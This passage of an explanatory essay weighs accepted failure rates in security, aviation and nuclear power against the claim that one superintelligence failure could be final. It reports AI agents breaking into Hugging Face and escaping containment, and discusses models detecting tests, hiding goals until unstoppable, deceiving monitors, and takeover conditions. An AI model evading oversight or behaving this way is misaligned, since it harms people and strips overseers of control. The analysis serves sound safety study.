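The two incidents of July 2026 happened in tests with unusually few safeguards, so public products would probably behave this way less often. AISI says it has no clear sign of such behavior outside tests, but warns that the behavior could become more common as models grow more capable. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behavior.

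Even a search of that size can miss behavior that matters in real use. If nobody found a case in 40,000 transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 13,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, agents used a million times a day would misbehave about 75 times a day.

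## How cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear power decide how much failure to accept

How much failure people accept depends largely on how much damage one failure does and whether anyone can repair it. A failure rate of one in 13,000 would be excellent for a spam filter but disastrous for an airliner's flight controls. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker relied on the same distinction when they contrasted security breaches with the failure of a superintelligent system. Cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear power have each had decades to work out how much failure to accept.

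### The price of preventing a breach

Companies accept some breaches because protection costs money, most breaches do limited damage, and staff can usually restore the system and fix the flaw. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned the trade-off between cost and damage into a formula. It uses these quantities:

- λ, the money a company loses if a breach occurs
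- *t*, the chance that somebody attacks
- *v*, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security
- *S(z, v)*, the chance that an attack succeeds after the company spends a further *z* dollars

If *L* stands for *t* × λ, the expected loss without further spending is *vL*, and the benefit of spending *z* is:

**net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

The company should keep spending until one more dollar of protection cuts the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar helps less than the one before and that no finite budget brings the risk to zero. They also assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. Such a company would regard a certain loss of $100 and a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 as equally bad.

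They studied two families of breach function, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β measure how well spending works. In both families, the best budget is always less than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

Suppose a breach would cost $1 million and there is a 40 percent chance of an attack, so *L* is $400,000. An attack has a 50 percent chance of success (*v* = 0.5), and spending lowers that chance according to the first family, with α = 0.00001 and β = 1. The best budget is then (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α, or $41,421. Gordon and Loeb give the same figure in a footnote, which misprints the 50 percent as 52.

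| Security spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $41,421 | 35% | $141,421 | $182,843 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 | 17% | $66,667 | $266,667 |

Even with the best budget, more than a third of attacks would succeed. A company that spent $100,000 would halve its risk, but on average it would be no better off than if it had spent nothing.

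Some information may not be worth protecting. In the second family, with the same α and *L*, the best budget is zero if *v* is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. Above 70 percent, the information is so exposed that a useful improvement would cost more than it saves.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent limit held for other breach functions that meet their assumptions, and later work found some that justify spending more. The limit also assumes a fixed probability of attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead models an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the defender's best budget can be as high as the whole potential loss.

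Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for instance after news of a flaw spreads. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. With the settings in one simulation, an attack triggers 0.6 more on average, and those trigger others, so in the long run there are 2.5 times as many attacks as there would be without the bursts. In the model, a company that raises its spending when a burst begins does better than one with a fixed plan.

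### When the loss has no limit

If the breach in the example would cost $10 billion instead of $1 million, the best budget rises to about $14 million. That is only 0.7 percent of the expected loss, because spending is so effective in this family of functions. The company would still have about a 1 in 700 chance of being attacked and losing the $10 billion. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of such companies might accept those odds, but people who depend on a single company that couldn't survive the loss would probably pay for better odds.

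The formula stops working if the loss is unlimited. Every finite budget leaves some chance of a breach, and multiplying that chance by an unlimited loss gives an unlimited expected loss, so every finite budget comes out equally bad.

Gordon and Loeb assume that the loss is below some very large amount, and say their model does not cover national assets or catastrophic losses. They also note that a company that dislikes risk should spend more on security than a risk-neutral one. The model therefore does not justify tolerating failures that nobody could recover from. For such failures, people have to limit the probability directly or change the system so that a failure does less damage.

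### Detecting, responding and recovering

The loss from a breach depends partly on how quickly somebody notices it and repairs the damage. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, divides security work into six functions in its Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover setting policy, knowing what needs protection and putting safeguards in place. The other three are for attacks that get past those safeguards:

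- **Detect:** find and analyze signs of a possible attack.
- **Respond:** contain the effects, investigate and tell the people who need to know.
- **Recover:** restore the affected systems and return to normal operation.

Detection has to run continuously, and the means to respond and recover have to be ready before an incident. Late detection delays both response and recovery, as when OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

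In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, put this approach under unusual strain. Either could let a stranger run code on someone else's server. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid. Both flaws were in ordinary software, so they were not AI failures, but researchers used AI to find ways to exploit them.

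The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer found the first signs of a memory problem in PHP in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one, so work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls this delay a "structural failure". On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem.

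The foundation planned to get the fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them. On October 20, two days before the planned release, identifying details leaked, and the PHP project published emergency fixes the next day. Some organizations took their sites offline before the repairs were made. The Dutch government closed its public portal and DigiD, its login system, and Finland stopped all its public online government services, according to Hayashi (2026) in the Japanese outlet ITmedia. Japanese banks also went offline.

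*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread exploitation as of the afternoon of October 26. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but these were on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack.

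Some real attacks had already succeeded by then. The security firm Dream reported 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on October 23 and 24 (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). In an organization affiliated with the US government, the intruders obtained passwords, private keys and a map of the network, and probably still had access. Early counts of security breaches, like early counts of AI incidents, can therefore be too low.

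The response probably prevented many break-ins, but luck helped too. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits both the coordinated release and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Future flaws might be easier to exploit. On November 19, PHP's developers released fixes for seven more critical flaws, including one that an October fix had not fully repaired, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

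Getting every server running again doesn't fully reverse a breach. An organization can replace a stolen password, but the intruder still knows the layout of its network. Lost secrecy often can't be restored, and companies tolerate such breaches mainly because the harm is limited.

### Where security accepts far less

Security engineers set much stricter limits when one breach would undermine everything else. A root key is a secret number used to certify other keys, directly or through a chain, so that computers will accept them. The organization ICANN keeps the root key for the internet's address system in tamper-resistant devices at two US sites. Staff can't use it without at least three of the seven outsiders designated for that site.

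A failure involving a key of this kind can be final for some people and not for others. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one of them to spy on Google users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, which went bankrupt within weeks. Other companies took over its work, and the internet recovered.

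Nuclear command systems have to block every unauthorized launch while still allowing an authorized one. The United States uses coded locks and requires two people to act together. Its 1968 design criteria limit the chance of accidental detonation to less than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. These limits cover the weapon itself, not false alarms like the Soviet one of 1983.

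### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

US and European regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as happening about once per billion flight hours at most. They derived this number from past accidents. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided that rate equally among them. They also require that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

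The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals for nuclear power in 1986. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Engineers work with simpler limits of less than one accident with core damage in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and less than one large early release of radiation in 100,000 reactor-years.

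The table shows how many events these targets would still allow if the world has 440 reactors and 25,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Event | Target | Number the target would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an airliner through one particular kind of system failure | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 1 every 13 years |
| Loss of an airliner through any system failure | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 7 or 8 a year |
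| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 1 every 23 years |
| Large early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 1 every 230 years |

An airliner that only just met the aviation target would have about one chance in 3,300 of a catastrophic system failure each year. That is three times the limit for core damage in a reactor, although the aviation target sounds much stricter because it contains the word "billion". The reactor limit is stricter partly because a plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, while a reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable.

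Aviation and nuclear power both accept some failure, because eliminating it would require grounding every aircraft or closing every reactor. People would then lose the benefits or turn to alternatives with their own dangers, such as driving instead of flying.

### The accident records

Flying has become much safer as air travel has grown. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), estimate that a passenger's risk of dying per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, a 39-fold improvement. Airlines carried roughly ten times as many passengers in 2019 as in the mid-1970s, so with a 39th of the risk, annual deaths would fall by about three quarters.

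Airliners also became more capable over this period, with software taking over much of the work of flying. The safety record therefore shows that failures don't have to multiply as a technology becomes more capable and more widely used. The improvement depended on governments investigating crashes, publishing the causes and making airlines and manufacturers act on them. Crashes were terrible for the people on board, but the industry could still learn from each one.

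The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how a numerical safety target can give false assurance. An automatic system that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds, so the one-in-a-billion requirement did not apply. After the first crash, in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

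Nuclear power has had far fewer serious accidents, so its record is harder to interpret. In about 20,000 reactor-years, commercial reactors have had three accidents that badly damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If reactors exactly met the target of one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two, and three or more would happen by chance about 32 percent of the time. The record therefore doesn't show that the industry missed the target, which was set after most of the reactors were built.

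The count rises to five if it covers damaged reactors, because three melted down at Fukushima. One tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the backup power that several reactors needed, so those three failures were not independent.

A few accidents account for most of the harm. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, 2015) covers 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and attributes 60 percent of the total financial damage to Fukushima. The rate of accidents fell over the decades. After Three Mile Island, moderately costly accidents also became less common, but the largest became more extreme. An industry can therefore have fewer failures and still suffer greater losses.

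Wheatley and colleagues fitted the later damage to a Pareto distribution, a curve in which very large events are rare but not negligible, with a tail index of 0.55. When that index is 1 or less, the curve has no finite average, so the average cost of past accidents is a poor guide to future costs, because one new disaster can exceed all the earlier ones combined. Real damage must have some upper limit, but nobody knows what it is. Gordon and Loeb left this situation out of their model.

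The nuclear industry has so few disasters to study that it has to learn from near misses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments misled them. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned that operators elsewhere needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach them. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence of events destroyed a reactor core at Three Mile Island.

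### Showing that a failure rate is low

It is much easier to set a very low target than to show that a system meets it. A system with a chance *p* of failing in each independent trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* trials in a row. The highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For large *n*, the answer is:

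**upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n**

To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one system about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running at once about 342 years. If one failure occurred during testing, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

The same rule applies to the nuclear target. Even if the world's reactors had never had an accident, their 20,000 reactor-years of operation would show only that the rate of core damage was below about one in 6,700 per reactor-year. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take another 10,000 accident-free reactor-years.

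Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a common way around the problem, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority result. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that affects both, they will fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often.

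Experiments had already shown that programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers can't assume separately written programs fail independently, and that testing whether they do would take as long as testing the complete system. The same problem arises when AI models check one another, because they often share errors.

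Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and the software then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *x* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *x*). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of completing 10,000 more. Anyone much more confident must be relying on other evidence, such as the quality of the design or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps, but doubt that it can justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

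Aviation regulators require manufacturers to develop software through a process that becomes stricter as the consequences of an error become more severe, with detailed requirements, reviews and tests that exercise every decision in the code. This process makes errors less likely, but it doesn't produce a measured failure rate, and regulators don't ask for one. Much of it is hard to apply to a trained model, which has no written rules to review.

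Some AI systems have an advantage over aircraft because they build up experience very quickly. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would pass three billion in a month. In principle, its developer could show that a certain kind of failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in a billion, provided somebody would notice every case. The count would start again with each new model, and would be a poor guide to failures if users began to give the model different work. This method also requires releasing the system first, which is reasonable for failures that people can repair.

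## The argument that one failure of a general system could be final

In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued that nobody could recover from the failure of a superintelligent system. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. If the safety mechanisms of a superintelligent system fail, "everyone may lose everything".
3. People get another chance after a security breach, but they would not get one after this, so they could not learn from the failure.
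4. Success is all or nothing. Either people have a safe, controlled superintelligence or they don't.
5. The goal must therefore be zero failures, which nobody can achieve because every security system eventually fails.

Yampolskiy repeated the argument in the 2018 journal version. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down this and other interviews from the same podcast into premises. In that breakdown, Yampolskiy equates guaranteeing permanent safety with writing the most complex software ever made without any bugs, then keeping it bug-free for a century or more.

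Even if all four premises are true, the goal of zero failures is a poor guide to action. A system with a 50% chance of destroying humanity and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance both miss that goal, but anybody would prefer the second. The 2016 paper allows that engineers might build a "probabilistically safe system". So the size of the chance matters, and so does whether people can keep it small for as long as the system exists.

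### Does every security system fail?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call this premise the "Fundamental Theorem of Security", though they offer examples rather than a proof. People have picked locks, escaped from supermax prisons, emptied bank vaults and hacked computers. These examples show that every kind of protection has failed somewhere, but plenty of individual locks keep burglars out for as long as they are in use. No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident or without authorization since 1945. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's answer to any such record is to "just wait longer", so no record, however long, could count against the premise.

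As a claim about probability, the premise depends on how the risk changes over time. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a final failure in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if none has happened before, and so on. Then:

**chance of a final failure within *n* years = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

The system has a chance of never failing if its yearly risks of failure add up to a finite total and failure is not certain in any single year. If the total grows without limit, the system is certain to fail eventually.

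The table applies the formula to four cases that each start with a 1 percent risk. In one, the risk halves about every nine years, the same pace as the 39-fold improvement in airline safety since the 1970s.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of failure within 100 years | Chance of failure ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 5% | Certain |
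| Halves every nine years | 13% | 13% |
| Halves every year | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, failure is mathematically certain to happen eventually, but its probability does not reach 50 percent for more than 10^29 years, far longer than the universe has existed.

The risk could also rise. If the annual risk started at 0.1 percent and doubled every year as systems became more capable, the chance of a final failure within ten years would be 72 percent. A finite sum under some other pattern of risk would not lower that chance.

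### What could make the risk fall fast enough

Nobody could investigate a final failure the way governments investigate plane crashes, so engineers would have to learn from smaller failures and near misses. Even if the risk fell as fast as it has for airlines, a starting risk of 1 percent would add up to a total of 13 percent, and few people would accept that risk to humanity's survival. The risk would have to start much lower or fall much faster.

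A mathematical proof that software meets its specification could reduce the risk in one step. AI might also speed up safety work, if each generation of trustworthy systems helped people check the next. Or people could use a superintelligent system for a limited time and then shut it down, since a system that isn't running adds nothing to the total risk.

Yampolskiy doubts that proofs can do this for a system that keeps learning. In the premises that Koçak and colleagues extracted, he says a system that can modify itself can store parts of its code elsewhere in its environment. A proof about the code engineers examined would not cover those parts. He also expects such a system to keep interacting with people who want to misuse it. Even if a proof held, it would cover only what the specification included. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think nobody could write down human values, because those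 values are inconsistent and keep changing.

His comparison with bug-free software sets the standard too high. Most bugs are harmless, and a safe system could have thousands of them as long as none led to a catastrophe. But a capable system trying to get around its restrictions would search for bugs rather than run into them at random, so the number of bugs would matter less than whether it could find one that let it out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within days of a repair because they kept looking for other weaknesses.

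Nobody has data that could settle which pattern the risk will follow. Yampolskiy can't conclude that catastrophe is certain just because no system is perfectly secure; he also has to assume that the risk won't fall quickly. But a small risk in any one year doesn't justify his critics in dismissing the danger, because small yearly risks can add up.

### What would make a failure final

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that a single failure of a superintelligent system "may" cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most of its failures presumably would not. A superintelligent system that gave somebody the wrong train time would have failed, and the passenger could catch the next train. For a failure to be beyond recovery, the system would probably need all of the following:

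- a way to kill people or overpower them for good, such as a pathogen or control over weapons
- enough secrecy or speed to use it before anyone could respond
- a way to survive attempts to shut it down, such as copies on computers that nobody knew about
- electricity, hardware and repairs that did not depend on people's cooperation

The last two would matter less if the first harmful act killed everyone, and a system that never sought to survive could still do irreparable harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) illustrates a sudden loss of control with a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. In this model, the AI does not need to intend a catastrophe, only to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that lead to one.

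The same paper notes that people who discuss sudden loss of control tend to spend little effort on concrete scenarios. One reason is that, according to a school of thought described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), it is impossible to predict what an escaped superintelligence would do. This school still holds that activating one before solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) is irreversible, because an unaligned superintelligence would prevent people from regaining control or changing its goals.

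Critics can fairly object that a catastrophe with no specified mechanism is hard to estimate and impossible to disprove. The usual answer is an analogy with chess. A beginner who plays a world champion can't predict the champion's moves but can be confident of losing. The analogy is sound but limited, because a champion who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player. An AI that starts with no factories, army or legal authority also has a handicap, and nobody knows how much intelligence it would need to overcome it.

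Failures also come in degrees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out an illustrative sequence in which technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally preservation or recovery all fail. A failure of the first three safeguards could be terrible and still leave people able to intervene. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued goals OpenAI had not given them and broke out of containment, but intervention worked and both companies recovered.

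### Safe because they are weak

Today's models may lack what they would need to cause a final failure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and it treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere without the company knowing. If such misalignment did exist, though, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent catastrophic harm.

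METR, the research group that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the public version leaves out made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

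Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If METR is right, a failure of these models would not have been final because they were not capable enough to cause a final one. That is good news about July 2026, but it gives no reason to expect the same of more capable models.

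METR's other reviews follow the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It agreed mainly because later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do this work in key fields. Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

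By November the margin looked thinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from automated research had been low for the models of July 15, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A safety case that relies on a model's weakness depends on accurate measurements of its capabilities, so if those measurements are wrong, the case could fail without anybody noticing.

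Anthropic's own risk assessments have also risen. In 2025 it described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

### Can people learn before the attempt that counts?

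According to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, "only one test run would ever be possible" with a superintelligent system. Software companies normally release an almost finished product to volunteers, who report the bugs. They reject this method for superintelligence, and add that the effects of a failure might appear immediately or years later, nearby or on the other side of the world.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks developers will get many attempts because AI will improve gradually. He said on the same podcast that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. For example, a person's own AI assistant would block another AI's attempt to manipulate them, much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody will keep a decisive lead.

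Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with Yampolskiy's. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues do not judge who is right, and the two men, who were interviewed separately, might have narrowed their disagreement in a real debate. Still, the comparison suggests that evidence about the speed of progress or recovery from serious failures could change an open-minded listener's view.

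Developers could estimate the chance of a rare failure before it has ever happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) examines how likely a model is to give at least one dangerous answer, such as working instructions for making chlorine gas, when it answers many more queries than anyone can test. Counting dangerous answers in a small test is of little use, because the count will often be zero. The researchers instead give each query a continuous risk score, and find that the risk grows predictably from the small test to large-scale use.

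In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that such rehearsals differ from the attempt that matters, because engineers can safely study an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people. The engineers' methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, after years of preparation, because one program supplied thruster data in imperial units to another that expected metric ones.

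Unlike a space probe, an AI that has an unwanted goal and understands its situation could do better by behaving well until it is strong enough to succeed. More testing of weak systems would then produce more good behavior and more misplaced confidence. Newer Claude models already mention more often than older ones that they are being tested. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited because models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, and because their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

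But there may be no single moment when an AI becomes strong enough for one failure to be final. What a system can do depends on the access people give it and on what other systems are running, and both can change in small steps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. They expect organizations to let a system make important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones.

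A gradual rollout helps most when bad behavior shows up along the way. Suppose a company extends a system's access in ten steps, and each step has a 30 percent chance of revealing an unwanted goal. The chance of missing the goal at all ten steps is less than 3 percent. But if the system behaves well until people can no longer stop it, the company will miss the goal at every step before then, no matter how many steps it adds.

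The agents of July 2026 attacked early instead of waiting, left tens of thousands of messages behind and lost their access, as we would expect if LeCun is right. But a system that hid successfully would not be in the record, so we can't tell from the visible cases how many systems would wait. A better check is to test models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide a goal, because the researchers know what the evaluators should find.

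Companies would also have to stick to the steps, and a company that fears losing to a competitor has a reason to skip one.

### Is the outcome all or nothing?

One version of this premise concerns an AI's goals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses toy models to show that getting the goals nearly right does not guarantee a result nearly as good as developers hoped. In one example, a restaurant's objective increases with both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the highest-scoring option sacrifices satisfaction completely.

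For example, suppose a restaurant manager has ten units of effort to divide between meals and satisfaction. The objective gives three points for each unit spent on meals and one for each unit spent on satisfaction. An even split scores 20 points and spending everything on meals scores 30, so a system that maximizes the objective ignores satisfaction. But if the owner values the two amounts multiplied together, the even split is worth 25 and the system's choice is worth nothing, even though its objective rewarded both meals and satisfaction.

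The paper finds that catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when researchers in the model can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. It does not estimate how likely they are, because that depends on which wrong objective the system ends up with.

The same example can count against the premise, because the harm depends on how thoroughly the system maximizes. The paper mentions "quantilizers", designs that choose at random from the better options rather than always taking the best. If the manager chose at random from the five highest-scoring whole-number splits, the result would be worth 14 on average, which is less than 25 but well above zero. A developer might still prefer the maximizer because it scores better on the objective everyone can see.

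The other version of the premise concerns everything outside the AI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compare making an AI safe with making a human safe. Laws, education, religion and punishment have failed to produce people who never lie, steal or kill, and the best anyone can hope for is to reduce such behavior to "levels that our society can survive". They intend this to show that the problem is hopeless, but it also describes a partial success. Societies survive dangerous people because locks, police, courts and rival powers limit what any one of them can do.

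Yampolskiy and Spellchecker reply that people behave badly in proportion to what they can get away with, and that powerful dictators commit genocide. The protection works because people are roughly equal in ability. The dispute is over whether it would work on something far more able than all of them.

### Defenses outside the model

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad range of defenses, with alignment as only one of them. They consider resilience the most neglected defense and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society has to be able to cope when someone's model misbehaves or a criminal uses one that works as intended.

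Some measures that build resilience are ordinary and don't require anyone to know what goals a model has. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI placed them. A hospital can keep paper procedures for when its software fails, and an electricity company can train staff to run the grid by hand.

Many organizations are moving the other way. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If operators lose the skill to run a system without AI, they may be unable to recover from a failure that they could once have recovered from. Whether a failure is final therefore depends partly on decisions unrelated to how intelligent the AI is.

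Several defenses protect much better than one, provided they don't fail together. A shared cause of failure can undo most of the benefit, as it can with separately written programs. If six independent barriers each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that all six fail is one in a million. Adding a one in a hundred chance of something that defeats them all raises the overall risk to slightly more than one in a hundred.

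*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or together. Deception is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of failure, since a model that can fool its evaluators may also fool the software that monitors it. Barriers of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. For example, learning to deceive a monitor does not teach a model how to defeat a DNA company's screening or an offline backup.

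Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that resilience works only if someone survives to recover, as when a power company restores the grid after a failure. Nobody could recover from extinction, and a superintelligent opponent would look for the weakest defense instead of testing each in turn. Resilience might stop many lesser failures without preventing the one that Yampolskiy fears.

Kapoor and colleagues reject the assumption behind this reply. They argue that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, treat superintelligence as all-powerful and so ignore everything that slows technology down, such as organizations, regulation and physical processes. As evidence that capabilities have limits too, they cite a test in which leading agents tried to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

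That result needs updating often, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with better models. METR's finding that Anthropic's models may have passed an early-warning threshold for automated research is evidence against the result. Bottlenecks also protect people only if the AI has to go through them. A slow approval process delays a new medicine, for example, but it would not delay a system that ignores the law.

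Neither side has shown that the outcome must be all or nothing, or that it can't be. The premise is false for the systems of 2026, which people have repeatedly caught and stopped. It could become true of a system that met all the conditions for a final failure, and efforts to build resilience are partly meant to make those conditions harder to meet.

### Narrow AI only

In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker recommended building narrow systems, which they expected to provide most of the conceivable benefits of AI. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not sort mail without a redesign, so it could not take over a country. They also said that separating narrow projects from those that might lead to general AI was an open problem.

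That problem has become harder since then. The most widely used AI products of 2026 are general systems, and a rule that allowed only narrow ones would take them away from more than a billion people. A regulator would also have to decide whether a company that connected a hundred narrow systems had built a general one. Narrow systems can also do terrible harm, and a Soviet one nearly did when it gave a false alarm in 1983. But they are a real alternative for specific purposes. A laboratory predicting the shapes of proteins does not need a system that can also write emails and run code.

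*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) takes a different approach. For example, a system might be highly intelligent but know nothing about making pathogens, and people might keep the final say over what it does. This would preserve more of the benefits than a rule allowing only narrow systems, but it would give less protection if a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the missing knowledge for itself.

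### A ban or a pause

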